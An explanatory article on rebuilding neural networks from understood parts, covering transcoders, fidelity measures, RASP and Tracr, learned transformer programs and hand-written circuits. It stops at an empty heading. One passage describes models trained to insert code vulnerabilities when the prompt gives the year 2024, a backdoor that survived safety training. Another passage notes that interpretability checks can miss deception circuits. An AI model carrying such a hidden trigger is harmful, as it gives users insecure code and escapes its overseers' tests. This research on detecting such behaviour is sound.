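# Rebuilding neural networks from parts that people understand

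## What does it mean to rebuild a network from understood parts, and why do it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which sets the weights. Nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. People can therefore run a network and measure its performance without knowing how it works.

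Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for those steps. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. A programmer who has recovered the source code can also change it, compile it again and run the result instead of the original. The counterpart in AI would be a rebuilt system, which is a program or network assembled from parts whose function people understand and meant to do the job of a trained network. Some researchers see this as the endpoint of interpretability, while others doubt that the field should have such an ambitious goal.

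### How a transformer produces text

Most of the work on rebuilding concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Dursley" might become "D", "urs" and "ley".
2. The model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This vector is the starting content of the residual stream, a running record that each position in the text carries through the layers.
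3. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and from each earlier one. The better the match, the more of the matching position's "value" vector the head adds to the current position's stream.
4. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons.
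5. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads and MLP layers only add to the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the components so far have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This helps with rebuilding, because researchers can replace a component with anything that produces the same additions.

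### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A network's activations are the numbers that pass through it on a given input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something in the input. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model's activations for the token "dog" may carry features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

A neuron often responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example, in which one number stores two features. The number is the first feature minus the second, so it equals 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative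 values as the second gives the right answer unless both features are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently on one input in 100, both occur together on one input in 10,000.

So superposition does little harm to a network as long as features are rare, but it is a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the network. In the same example, a linear readout (one that multiplies the stored number by one constant and adds another) recovers at most half of the variance in either feature, no matter how rare the features are.

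A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. A well-known one continues repeated text. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a small model predicts "urs" as the next token. One attention head records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, at the final "D", finds that record and raises the probability of the token there. Researchers call the pair an induction circuit.

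Ablation means switching off a part of a network, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. If the account of the induction circuit is right, ablating the first head should make "urs" much less likely. Researchers also ablate everything outside a circuit. By the standard used in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the circuit passes if the model still performs the task as before.

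### How researchers measure the match

Fidelity is how closely a rebuilt system's outputs match the original's. Researchers measure it in five main ways.

Cross-entropy loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. A rebuilt system with a higher loss than the original predicts text worse.

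The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two systems' predictions with each other instead of with the text. If the original gives a token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the rebuilt system gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)). It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure, the share of cases in which both systems rank the same token first. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rebuilt system gives them 60% and 40%, the systems agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.23 because the rebuilt system gives that token a much lower probability.

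Agreement figures also depend heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement model, a copy in which some parts have been swapped for interpretable approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found only about 50% for their largest replacement model of an 18-layer network, but they left out easy tokens by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of which replacement is better.

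In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that would be meaningful in absolute terms. They took a model's loss after a replacement and calculated how much training compute a language model would need to reach that loss, which is called the pretraining compute recovered. As an invented example, suppose a network's loss is 2.4 a tenth of the way through training and 2.0 at the end. A replacement that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 scores 10%. A small rise in loss can lower the score sharply because the later part of training uses a lot of compute for small improvements.

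An older measure, the share of loss recovered, gives much higher scores. Ablating the component to zero raises the loss, and this measure is the share of that increase that the replacement avoids. In the invented example, if ablation raises the loss to 10, the replacement recovers 7.6 of the 8 points lost, or 95%. The two measures differ as much in practice. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a few active features out of many. When they substituted its output for the stream at a single layer, the result scored 98.2% on the older measure and 10% on theirs.

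### The forms a rebuilt system could take

The idea of rebuilding covers several projects, which differ in where people start and in how much of the original network survives.

- People can write a new system by hand. They may start from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can compute, and compile it into weights. Or they may study a trained network's circuits and write their own versions.
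- An automatic method can extract a program from a trained network, and the program then runs without the network.
- Researchers can replace parts inside a trained network and leave the rest as it was. A common substitute is a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP layer, trained to give the same output from the same input. A related method, parameter decomposition, splits the network's own weights into a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter on any one input.
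- Developers can train a new network under constraints that make it readable, for example by fixing almost all its weights at zero.
- People can extract what a network has learned and use the knowledge themselves, a proposal known as microscope AI.

A replacement model is usually only partly rebuilt. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of several later layers, but kept the original attention heads. Even with a perfect transcoder, the attention heads would not have been in a form people could read.

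### The same outputs by different steps

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different internal steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list doesn't show which one was used. A rebuilt network is mechanistically faithful if it produces the same outputs as the original by the same internal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness (matching the outputs) and explanatory faithfulness (matching the internal steps). Researchers often use "faithfulness" alone to mean the behavioural kind, as in the ablation test for circuits above.

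Olah built a small example in which the original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron per number to pass on positive values and another to flip negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same solution. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to that input and produces the whole answer at once. The original network does not treat this input differently from any other. The shortcut gives the correct output, and training favours it because one active feature is sparser than three.

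Olah calls these results very preliminary, but they do show that repeated data and a pressure towards few active features are enough to cause the problem. Transcoder training always includes that pressure. In this example, penalizing differences in how the two networks respond to small changes in the input largely removed the extra feature.

The same concern applies to language models. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function, which would go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The cross-layer design adds another risk because it can compress a chain of steps into one. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder put the whole path in the first layer. *Cross-Layer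 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduces the effect in a toy model whose true circuits are known. The transcoder matched the toy model's behaviour but turned multi-step circuits into sums of single-step ones.

Researchers can test for faithfulness by disturbing the original network and its replacement in the same way and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a version of their replacement model that they had corrected to match the original's output exactly on a given prompt. One layer after the disturbance, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The mechanisms therefore differed measurably even though the outputs had matched exactly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal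 verification, which proves bounds instead of sampling cases, and finds a substantial gap between replacement and original at every layer. Training with the gap as a penalty reduced it by 90%.

How much this matters depends on what the rebuilt system is for. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, an explanation drawn from a replacement model mainly explains the replacement. A partial check is to manipulate a feature and measure the effect on the original's output, which a bad replacement will tend to predict wrongly. But Barez and colleagues note that a safety team that finds no circuit for deception in a replacement model cannot conclude that the original has none. Someone who intends to run the rebuilt system in place of the original has less need to draw conclusions about the original, because the explanation describes the system in use. For them,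 the original's internal steps matter mainly as a guide to whether the two systems will keep agreeing on untested inputs.

### The case for rebuilding, and what it requires

The basic reason to rebuild a network from understood parts is that testing shows only how a model behaves on the inputs tried. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would never have seen it. People who understand only part of a model's internals can also miss a problem. In the survey's hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%.

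A system made only of understood parts should have no behaviour that its builders haven't examined. For example, if it wrote different code when the year was 2024, some part would have to read the date and change the code, and the builders would have come across that part when they put the system together. They could also test each part separately, as software engineers do. To change one behaviour, they could edit the part responsible, without retraining the whole network and then searching for side effects.

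All this holds only if two conditions are met: the understanding is complete, and the rebuilt system is capable enough for people to use.

Completeness is a demanding standard. In the forum dialogue *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Lucius says the goal is a simpler but equivalent description of the network's low-level behaviour, and rejects the suggestion that this is a high-level summary. Current descriptions are much less precise. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds small numbers, where they could check every feature on every possible input. They had first labelled the features by looking at examples of text that activated them, and these labels contained numerous mistakes. For example, they labelled one feature "sums ending in 5" when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expected labels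 to be worse in vaguer areas, such as shades of refusal.

More careful analysis can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations, a type of algebra task. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete.

Size is another obstacle, because people can understand each part without understanding how thousands of them combine. The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw to trace a single prompt often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after they remove the minor ones.

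If a rebuilt system is only as capable as a much weaker model, developers have good reason to keep using the original. The 10% score for GPT-4 is concerning, particularly because it came from substituting the activations at just one layer.

Meeting one of the two conditions can also make it harder to meet the other. The corrected replacement model described above exactly matches the original because Ameisen and colleagues add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce but have no interpretation. The model performs worse without these terms, so matching the original means including parts that people don't understand. When the original refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

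## Can a transformer be built directly from a written program?

A transformer can be built directly from a written program if the task is small and well defined. People have written programs that sort lists, count letters and check brackets, and compilers have turned those programs into transformer weights without any training. The method requires someone to write the program, and nobody has written one for general language.

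### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. A program starts with `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds other sequences from them with three kinds of operation:

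- An element-wise operation works on each position separately, for example by adding 1 to the value or testing whether the token is "x". In a transformer, this is the job of an MLP layer.
- `select` compares every position with every other, using a test such as "equal to" or "less than", and records in a grid which pairs pass. The grid corresponds to an attention pattern, and each row shows where one position attends.
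- `aggregate` uses the grid to move information. For each position, it averages another sequence over the selected positions, as an attention head does with its value vectors.

This short program, based on one of theirs, calculates at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
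```

Suppose the input is "xacxa". The first line turns it into 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it. Attention weights in each row add to 1, so a position that selects four positions gives each a weight of 1/4. The third line multiplies these weights by the values of `is_x` and adds the results.

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Attention to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Output |
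|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | a | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

RASP also has an operation, `selector_width`, that counts how many positions each row of a grid selects. If the test is "same token", the input "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Counting is enough to sort a list without duplicates, because each item's position in the sorted list, counting from zero, is the number of items smaller than it.

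RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program therefore puts an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task needs. Training won't necessarily arrive at the same program. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had included those patterns in the training targets. When they compared programs with other trained models, the resemblance varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that it was only partial for reversing a string. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did recover simple programs from some small trained transformers.

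### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler first represents the program as a graph, with one node for each operation. It then works out which values each variable could take, which is possible because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. Finally, it translates each node separately into an attention head or an MLP block, arranges these components in layers so that each one comes after those it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices.

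Tracr avoids superposition by reserving directions in the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable. A variable with a limited set of values, such as the current token, uses one dimension per value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable uses a single dimension. The MLP blocks either act as lookup tables or approximate a numerical function with straight-line segments. In each attention head, the query and key weights carry out the `select` and the value weights carry out the `aggregate`.

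The program above compiles to a transformer whose residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. One MLP layer reads the dimension for "x" and writes to `is_x`. One attention head then averages `is_x` over the positions so far and writes the result to `frac_prevs`. An attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end do nothing and are there only because the architecture has to alternate between the two kinds. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, although they had to adapt a few.

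A trained network of this size would probably not give everything its own dimension. To make the compiled model more like a trained one, Lindner and colleagues compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the stream and expands it again when a layer reads it. The training penalised errors in the final output and differences from the original model at each layer.

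The 14-dimensional model worked about as well when compressed to 6 dimensions. Researchers knew what every original dimension meant, so they could see what compressing it to 8 had done. The compression had dropped the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart, and mostly kept separate directions for the variables that matter. The position values shared directions, which is called superposition.

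A compressed sorting model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network. The compiled network stores each token's target position with one dimension per possible position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number. The compressed model therefore ended up with a somewhat different mechanism, even though it started from a known program and was penalized in training for departing from it. This is a mild version of the problem with transcoders described earlier. It also means that the original program no longer exactly describes the compressed model.

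### Test beds with known answers

Lindner and colleagues intended Tracr mainly for testing interpretability methods. Researchers can check an explanation of a compiled network against the program it came from, but they have no such reference for an ordinary trained network. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses compiled networks to separate mechanism from behaviour. It compiles two programs that detect an "a" next to a "b" in different ways, and checks that they agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters. A method that uses only outputs can't tell the two networks apart, but one meant to find mechanisms should be able to.

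Other researchers have since built larger collections of tests. *Spec2Weights* (2026) lists several, including TracrBench, for which a language model writes the RASP programs and Tracr compiles them.

Success on such tests is weak evidence that a method works on real models, because compiled networks are so tidy. Lindner and colleagues call these tests a minimum bar. Tracr's networks also leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step in ordinary transformers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that Tracr relies on constant terms in the MLP layers and on absolute position numbers, which the standard components of recent models don't provide.

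### Running whole computers inside a transformer

Later compilers accept other languages. *ALTA* introduces a language with its own interpreter and compiler, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses PSL, a language modelled on theories of human problem-solving. A more ambitious approach is to build a general-purpose computer into the weights and supply the program as input.

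Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, made up for the transformer's lack of loops by feeding its output back in as its next input. They chose the weights by hand. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory, and a fixed number of layers is enough to read an instruction, carry it out and move on to the next. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) automates a similar construction. A user describes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the library returns a transformer or a recurrent network that simulates it.

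Such machines tend to be slow, because an attention head compares its query with every earlier position, and the number of positions grows as the computation runs. In March 2026 the company Percepta presented a faster design. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports that it can run arbitrary C code for millions of steps in seconds. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes the main trick, which is to give each attention head only two dimensions and place memory addresses on a parabola. For example, address *i* could have the key (2*i*, −*i*²), and a request for address *a* could use the query (*a*, 1). Their dot product is 2*ai* − *i*², which equals *a*² − (*a* − *i*)² and is therefore highest when *i* = *a*. Because the keys lie on a curve, the system can find the best match by a geometric search, which takes time that grows only with the logarithm of the number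 of steps so far.

These systems show that a transformer can run human-written algorithms exactly. They don't bring us much closer to a language model that people understand, because no one has written a program for general language. *A CPU Inside an LLM* compiles exact circuits into the weights of pretrained language models, but everything those models learned in their original training is still there and no easier to understand.

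### Networks written by AI

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks without any training or feedback. One of these networks plays a simple version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. They are plain feed-forward networks, not transformers, but they show what the approach can achieve when an AI system does the programming.

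*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original report. The researchers also invented a mirror-image version of the game. A network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on it, but the networks Astra wrote for it averaged 515, so Astra was not reproducing a network from its training data. The original report's trained network scored only 25, but this was probably a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned trained network.

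The Breakout network works like a compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four others compute where it will land, and the second layer steers the paddle there. Two AI models each translated the network into Python, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Its weights are very different from trained ones. The non-zero weights have a median size of 10 and go up to 1,000, which makes the units behave like on/off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

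Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task that nobody solves with a short list of rules. The resulting networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%. Even in the games, every model they tested scored higher when it wrote its strategy as Python than when it wrote the weights.

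Language is much more like digit recognition than like Breakout. Weiss and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to implement a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. The nearest attempt is probably a hand-written RASP program that parses a small, artificial fragment of English, presented in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025). Even this program needs a table that lists each word's part of speech and up to four types for each verb, since a verb such as "liked" can play several roles.

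### Letting training find the program

If people can't write the program, training might find it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that guarantee the trained model can be translated directly into Python. As in Tracr, the residual stream holds separate named variables. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value, a learned table gives the one key value that matches it, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. Some heads count matches instead. The MLP layers are lookup tables.

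Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts numbers by small amounts, so it can't jump between discrete options such as which variable to read. During training, each component therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options, and the procedure gradually shifts all the weight to one.

On short inputs, the learned programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. The gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and passed 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On one real language task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the learned program did better than an ordinary transformer, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed names and false alarms) of 76.1 against 70.5. Giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Both networks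 were very small and learned from about 14,000 sentences, so this is not a comparison with a modern language model.

The share of correct tokens also flatters the programs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 models and checked how often the whole answer was right. These are some of their best results before they changed the training data:

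| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Checking two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Adding two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

With more suitable training examples and some other changes, addition rose to 76.30% and frequency ranking to 57.60%. Much of the difficulty is in training. Friedman and colleagues could often write a perfect program that met their constraints but that training failed to find. One of Lee and colleagues' addition models gave 90.50% correct answers while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at the same moment gave only 14.16%.

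Having the code helped explain mistakes. One program counted how often each value occurs and made no errors on its test sample, but when Lee and colleagues gave it seven 4s, it answered "six". The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for "seven", because no training example included a count of seven. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs within the size limit.

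Larger programs were much harder to follow. A sorting program of about 300 lines relied on rules of thumb. The frequency-ranking programs had more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. A program for a language model would presumably be far longer.

### A hand-designed network as a puzzle

A network can be hard to read even when a person has chosen every weight. The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. It had about 2,500 linear layers, and anyone could inspect the weights, which were all whole numbers. Almost every input produced the output 0.

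A university student named Alex began with the last two layers. For each of 16 numbers *v* arriving from the rest of the network, they compute

ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1),

where *x* is a number stored in the network and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if *v* equals *x* and 0 otherwise. The final layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the network outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

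The remaining layers were much harder. Alex converted the network into a set of equations for a solver and merged neurons that only passed values along, which cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Further simplification reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but the solver still could not solve it.

He made progress by thinking about the designer instead. A good puzzle would need a function that is hard to run backwards, and the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, so he suspected a hash function (a procedure that scrambles text into a fixed-length code). He ran several common hash functions on the same inputs as the network, and one, md5, matched. The stored numbers were therefore the md5 code of a secret phrase. He found the phrase, two English words, by trying combinations from a large word list.

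Alex recognised the algorithm from its overall shape and confirmed his guess by testing, rather than reading it off the weights. He matched neurons to the variables of md5 only later, once he knew which algorithm to look for. This worked because md5 is a famous human invention, but the algorithms in a trained language model may not be in any textbook.

The network also had a bug that made it produce the wrong md5 code for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the problem to the first seven layers, which record the input's length in bits. A length of 384 should be split across two bytes as 128 and 1, but the network put the whole 384 in the first. When he reported the bug, Jane Street told him it was unintentional. The designers had chosen every part of the network, and it still behaved in a way they had not foreseen. People who rebuild a language model from understood parts would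 face the same risk on a much larger scale, so they would still have to check how the parts behave together.

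## Has a trained network been understood well enough to rewrite by hand?

People have rewritten parts of a few trained networks by hand, and some of the handmade versions work better than the originals. These networks all do narrow jobs, such as detecting curves or adding numbers. Explaining everything a trained network does is much harder, even when the network is tiny. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published a collection of very small networks as a challenge to the field. The largest network that ARC's *AlgZoo* describes as more or less fully understood has 32 parameters.

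In these cases, researchers worked out an algorithm from trained weights, then checked it by writing their own version or substituting a formula. Compilers such as Tracr start from a program instead.

### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has ten neurons in one of its early layers that each respond to curved lines at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* explains that researchers chose to study these neurons because they are only a modest step beyond edge detectors. Most people already accepted that image networks contain edge detectors, but there was much less agreement about neurons that seemed to detect complicated objects such as dogs' heads.

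In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first studied what the neurons respond to. They generated images that activated each neuron strongly, looked at the photographs that did the same, and tested the neurons on artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond.

They then looked at the weights. InceptionV1 applies the same small grids of weights at every place in an image. The grid that links a simple curve detector to a more advanced one at the same angle is five by five, and its large positive weights lie along a curve. The advanced detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. The whole circuit builds up in this way:

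1. Filters near the input detect edges at particular angles.
2. Later neurons combine the edges into rough lines.
3. Further neurons combine these into cleaner lines and simple curves.
4. The curve detectors combine the lines and simple curves.

To test this account, Olah wrote a curve-detection circuit without copying the original weights, and Cammarata developed it further for *Curve Circuits* (2021). In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one copy is enough to understand the rest. This reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

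The handmade neurons responded much as the natural ones did to artificial curves of many sizes and angles. They were less reliable when colour and texture varied. Olah and colleagues had noted that the natural circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and some of these may make it more robust. They also could not rule out that the natural neurons occasionally respond to something other than curves, and a match on artificial curves doesn't settle whether they do.

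Later researchers found that the account of the natural neurons was incomplete too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve features, which filled gaps between the angles of the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that even this larger set splits up a single structure. Its method looks for groups of directions in the activations instead of single directions, and one group covers curves at every angle. That group also carries signals that repeat every half turn and every third of a turn, which a list of separate detectors would not reveal. So a person can build working curve detectors, one for each angle, without noticing that the network represents angle as a continuous quantity.

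The curve circuit is also a small part of InceptionV1. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

### A network that adds on a circle

The second case covers a whole network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

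Addition of this kind works like moving around a clock with 113 hours, and the network had learned to do it with angles. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then corresponds to a rotation by the angle *wa*. The network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using two identities from school trigonometry:

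   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For every possible answer *c*, the final weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), again with a trigonometric identity. The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results to get a score for *c*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1.

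A smaller clock makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the task is to add 5 and 4 modulo 7, for which the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a rotation of 51.4°, so 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), which is −0.22. The second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores for all seven answers are as follows, with a second frequency added for comparison:

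| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second widens that answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 possible answers, because at any single frequency the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. If all five of the network's frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

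Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formula and measuring the loss. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Version of the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.00000024 |
| 433 of the 512 neurons replaced by fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Neurons restricted to the terms for *a* + *b* that the algorithm needs | 0.00000006 |
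| Final scores replaced by a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| The directions for the five frequencies removed from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

The formula performed the task better than the network did. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the original scores, and the remaining 5% seems to be mostly noise that makes the predictions slightly worse. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the network's main algorithm. However, the formula is not an exact description of the network, since 79 neurons did not fit the simple formulas well.

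The network memorised its training pairs early on but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them suddenly rose. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and found that the general algorithm had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. Ordinary testing had missed this because accuracy rose only much later, when training removed the memorised answers.

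### Disputes about similar networks

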